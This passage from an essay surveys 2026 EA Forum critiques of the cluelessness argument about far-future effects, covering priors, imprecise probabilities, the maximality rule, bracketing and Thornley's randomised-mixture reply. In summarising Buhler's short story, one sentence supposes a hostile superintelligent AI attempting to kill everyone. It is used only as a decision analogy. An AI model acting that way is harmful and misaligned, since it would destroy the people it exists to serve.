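In August 2026, critics replied to the argument during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026), the week's essay competition drew 76 entries, and the three judges, including DiGiovanni, said that none had significantly changed their minds.

In his entry, Toby Crisford denies that unmodelled effects should swamp modelled ones. He suggests that the agent start by assuming that the difference in value between two actions is usually no larger than the range of welfare one person might experience. Fragile arguments about vast effects then barely change the agent's estimates, while solid evidence that a charity prevents malaria changes them a lot. He compares this with fitting a curve to noisy data, where statisticians prefer a method whose answer changes little when the noise changes.

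Crisford defends the assumption by arguing that nobody knows the correct prior, so an agent may as well use one that makes good decisions possible. That would be a fair way to choose between priors that are otherwise equally plausible, but it is no evidence that the effects are small. Lola will also never see how the far future turns out, so she can't check the assumption the way a statistician can check a fitted curve against new data.

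Marc Moffett, in his reply on the EA Forum, looks for kinds of action whose good effects tend to last. His main example is education, because learning to read helps people learn other things and correct their mistakes. He adds that even selfish people try to avoid the worst outcomes, which gives later events a slight bias towards the good. Buhler objects that education could equally help people do large-scale harm. Moffett's idea at least gives agents something to investigate, but he accepts that the bias may be weak, and a weak reason is not enough to make one of two incomparable options better.

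### Whether a precise value is arbitrary

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that unawareness needs no special treatment. An agent can give the catch-all a probability and a value, as it does for any other state, and then maximise expected value. Considering the missing possibilities in more detail might change its decision, but so might learning more about possibilities already on its list. Neither makes its present choice irrational. They compare us with altruists in the Middle Ages, who would have overlooked the future benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

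DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty the agent can at least specify the outcomes it is weighing. It cannot do this for a catch-all, so it has no reason to pick one value over many others. The same problem arises for v*, because Karni and Vierø's axioms allow it to be almost any number.

Arbitrariness may be less damaging than he supposes. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a summary of an article by the philosopher Adam Elga, explains that Elga requires rational degrees of belief to be precise but does not claim that the evidence supports only one set of them. Two rational people could therefore settle on different numbers. Elga challenges anyone who prefers ranges of probability to supply an acceptable rule for acting on them.

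A pair of bets shows why that is hard. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain between 20 and 80 per cent. One bet pays 15 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains. The other pays 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it stays dry. Each bet's expected value ranges from −5 to 10, so the maximality rule allows the agent to turn down the first and then the second, even though taking both would guarantee a gain of 5.

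DiGiovanni's answer to a related objection applies here too. The agent's preferences allow it to look at the whole series of choices and follow a plan that avoids the sure loss. The objection works only if the agent must decide each step purely by what lies ahead, and he finds that requirement less plausible than his own premises.

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman object on more practical grounds that people who use precise numbers make better decisions. DiGiovanni replies that "better" needs a standard, such as average success over some collection of decisions, and that choosing the collection already amounts to choosing a precise distribution. This reply is unconvincing for familiar problems, where people can track results and see which method does better. It is much stronger for effects across the whole future, because nobody can track those results.

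DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, though he calls ranges the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. But when r is near 2, the choice between 1.9 and 2.1 determines whether the agent has any reason to prefer A. Ranges improve on single numbers only if every reasonable choice of endpoints leads to the same verdict. DiGiovanni thinks this condition holds for impartial altruism, because r is far above the threshold.

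### Learning from similar decisions

An agent could try to estimate r from its record. Grant and Quiggin's induction supports this, and this approach works well for actions like offering small bounties. Brian Tomasik extends the idea to much larger goals. He suggests that an altruist in 1800 could have guessed that promoting peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would be valuable, so these may still be among the best choices today.

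DiGiovanni accepts that such examples are evidence, but thinks the evidence is weak. What happened in the two centuries after 1800 depended mostly on people and their societies, whereas the far future may depend on things nobody has experienced, such as the settlement of space. The record of large-scale altruism also contains reversals. For example, telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems helpful, but if they switch to eating a larger number of smaller animals, more animals may suffer.

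Lewis points out that skilled forecasters beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions without modelling every cause. This shows that intuition can take some account of factors a person can't list. But the forecasters' questions resolve within a few years and involve governments and armies that behave in broadly familiar ways. Their success is therefore poor evidence that intuition can predict the effects of Lola's donation, though it is good evidence for questions like who will win next year's election.

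West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as one of limited thinking time. An agent may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. On this model, it can bound its unawareness and reduce it by deliberating for longer. That describes Layzell's circuits well, but not Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth, which he could not have corrected by thinking longer about the facts he had.

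### Rules other than unanimity

The maximality rule lets a single distribution block a ranking that all the others support. The pseudonymous JohannWolfgang opposes the rule in *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), and several other entrants looked for a replacement.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule always produces a ranking. With r at 100, A's worst value is −90 and B's is −94, so the agent should choose A. The ranking depends entirely on the exact endpoints, so if A's lowest possible value were −95, the agent should choose B.

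In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second prize in the competition, Magnus Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For A and B this is 4/(2r), which equals 2 when r is 1, about 0.67 when r is 3, and 0.02 when r is 100. The case for A weakens gradually as r grows, whereas under maximality it disappears as soon as r reaches 2.

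Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, doubted that the ends of the ranges are clear enough for this to help. With r at 100, lowering A's best value from 110 to 100 moves its midpoint from 10 to 5, below B's, so the formula then favours B. The formula also ignores effects that the options share. In the earlier example with a shared event worth up to 100, it again gives only 0.02, although A is better under every distribution. Clifton suggested looking at the midpoint of the differences instead, which would be 4.

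Elliott Thornley won first prize for an argument that accepts unanimity and still finds something for it to recommend. Aldred and Tremlett include Clifton's summary of it. Suppose the agent's set contains two distributions and everything between them, and its options have these expected values:

| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |
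| Toss a coin between X and Y | 5 | 5 |

Z is incomparable with X and with Y, so comparing the three options in pairs rules nothing out. But tossing a coin between X and Y is better than Z under every distribution, so the agent has a reason not to choose Z. The claim that it never has a reason to prefer anything is therefore false. In general, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best under any distribution, some random mixture of options is better than it under every distribution.

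This reply is the neatest, but it leaves X and Y unranked. Clifton objected that being the best option under one distribution is a weak reason to choose it, because the same option may be terrible under another. He also questioned whether a real agent could recognise a case like Z. An agent that can't specify its distributions will struggle to show that an option is best under none of them.

Another approach, called *bracketing*, has the agent set aside the consequences she can't assess and decide by the rest. Lola could choose a malaria prevention charity over the climate campaign because she knows the charity helps people alive today, even though she has no idea whether its remote effects are good or bad. Under bracketing, those effects give her no reason either way, whereas cancellation requires them to average zero.

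The result depends on how Lola groups the effects. One natural way is to group them by person. A writer using the name Impartial Partially defends a version that asks which option is better for each person and counts only the clear answers. DiGiovanni found this a well-motivated starting point, but he expects the donation to be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others. If he is right, Lola still has no reason to choose one option over the other.

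### Whether the argument forbids ordinary choices

Richard Ngo objects that people face the same difficulty in everyday life. Nobody has a complete model of what will happen if they change jobs or eat a sandwich, but people aren't clueless about such choices.

DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the missing details. People understand sandwiches well enough, and have eaten enough of them, that no reasonable way of filling in the details would make eating one for lunch a mistake. They have no comparable understanding or experience of improving the whole future.

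Buhler tests this reply in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story in which each station is a decision a little less clear than the last. At the first station, passengers only have to decline to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction. At the next, they can stop a hostile superintelligent AI from attempting to kill everyone. Stopping it has a small possible downside, because people who survived the attempt might learn from it and be safer afterwards. Later stations replace the AI with bioengineers, then with the leaders of nuclear states. The first station that Buhler tentatively labels as relevant to the real world involves trying to persuade the US government to take extinction risks from nuclear weapons more seriously.

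In Buhler's analogy, passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but nobody can say where that happens. The guide gets off before the first realistic station and admits she isn't sure of the exact point. A commenter objected that the opening cases are easy only because their descriptions include the long-run result, and that a button labelled only "extinction" would be harder to judge.

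A boundary can be blurred and still exist. But the blur means that DiGiovanni can't establish his conclusion for every real choice at once, since an agent may still have a reason to choose in some of them. He told one reader in August 2026 that, from an impartial point of view, we are probably clueless about how any two actions now available compare. He thought it plausible that much more evidence and better models would change this for some pairs.

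### What the agent may still go by

Nate Soares points out that an agent has to do something, however uncomfortable it is to put a number on its beliefs. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that being forced to choose doesn't give the agent a reason for either option. Someone who has to turn left or right in an unfamiliar maze will pick a direction but still won't know which way is out.

His conclusion also applies only to reasons that come from the impartial goal. An agent may have other reasons, such as honesty, compassion or care for its family, and these can guide it when the impartial goal doesn't. His background post *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that maximality permits a very wide range of actions. He blames this on the ambition of the goal, not on maximality.

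The other reasons may face the same problem. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes one judge's challenge that any plausible moral view has to take some account of consequences. All else equal, it should favour saving two drowning children rather than one. Compassion therefore also involves comparing effects, and saving a child will have unmodelled effects for centuries. Anyone who says compassion still favours saving two has to explain why those later effects are irrelevant to compassion, and the explanation will look a lot like bracketing.

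### When the ranking survives

The argument is weakest when the agent's goal covers a limited place and time. The Governor cares only about snakes and money in his own district. His utility with the bounty must be between −5 and −1, whatever anyone does in the next century.

Bounds like these don't produce a ranking by themselves, because his utility without the bounty could be anywhere from −4 to 0. He also needs a record of how often earlier bounties led to surprises. On the earlier assumption, a surprise under the bounty is worth −4 on average, and inaction is worth −2 however often it surprises him. If the record shows that the chance of a surprise under the bounty is between 5 and 15 per cent, the bounty is worth between −1.45 and −1.15, so it is better than inaction under every distribution. If the record is so thin that the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, the bounty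 is worth between −2.5 and −1.15, and he can't rank the two.

Knowledge of mechanisms can also justify ruling out effects when the record is short. A doctor who understands how a drug acts in the body, and how the body gets rid of it, can rule out many effects without having seen thousands of patients. This confidence is sometimes misplaced, as it was for whoever unplugged the soldering iron near Layzell's oscillators, but that mistake only stopped a circuit. An agent can tolerate a gap in its understanding when the goal limits how much harm the gap can cause.

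Reversible steps can also keep the options comparable. Suppose the unmodelled effects of A and B can each add or subtract up to 0.5 a month. If the agent commits for ten years, r reaches 60 and the options are incomparable. If it reviews its choice after three months and can undo the effects from then on, r is only 1.5, and A's lead is between 1 and 7. The agent must notice the effects by the time of the review, so reversibility doesn't help when a policy's harms are slow or invisible.

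Far-future goals lack all of these advantages. Even caution doesn't clearly help, since saving money or doing more research could lead the agent to choose a worse project later. If Lola cared only about deaths from heat in one region over the next decade, geoengineering would still be unfamiliar, but she could compare the campaign with shaded streets and cooled public buildings, whose effects on those deaths people can measure within a few summers.
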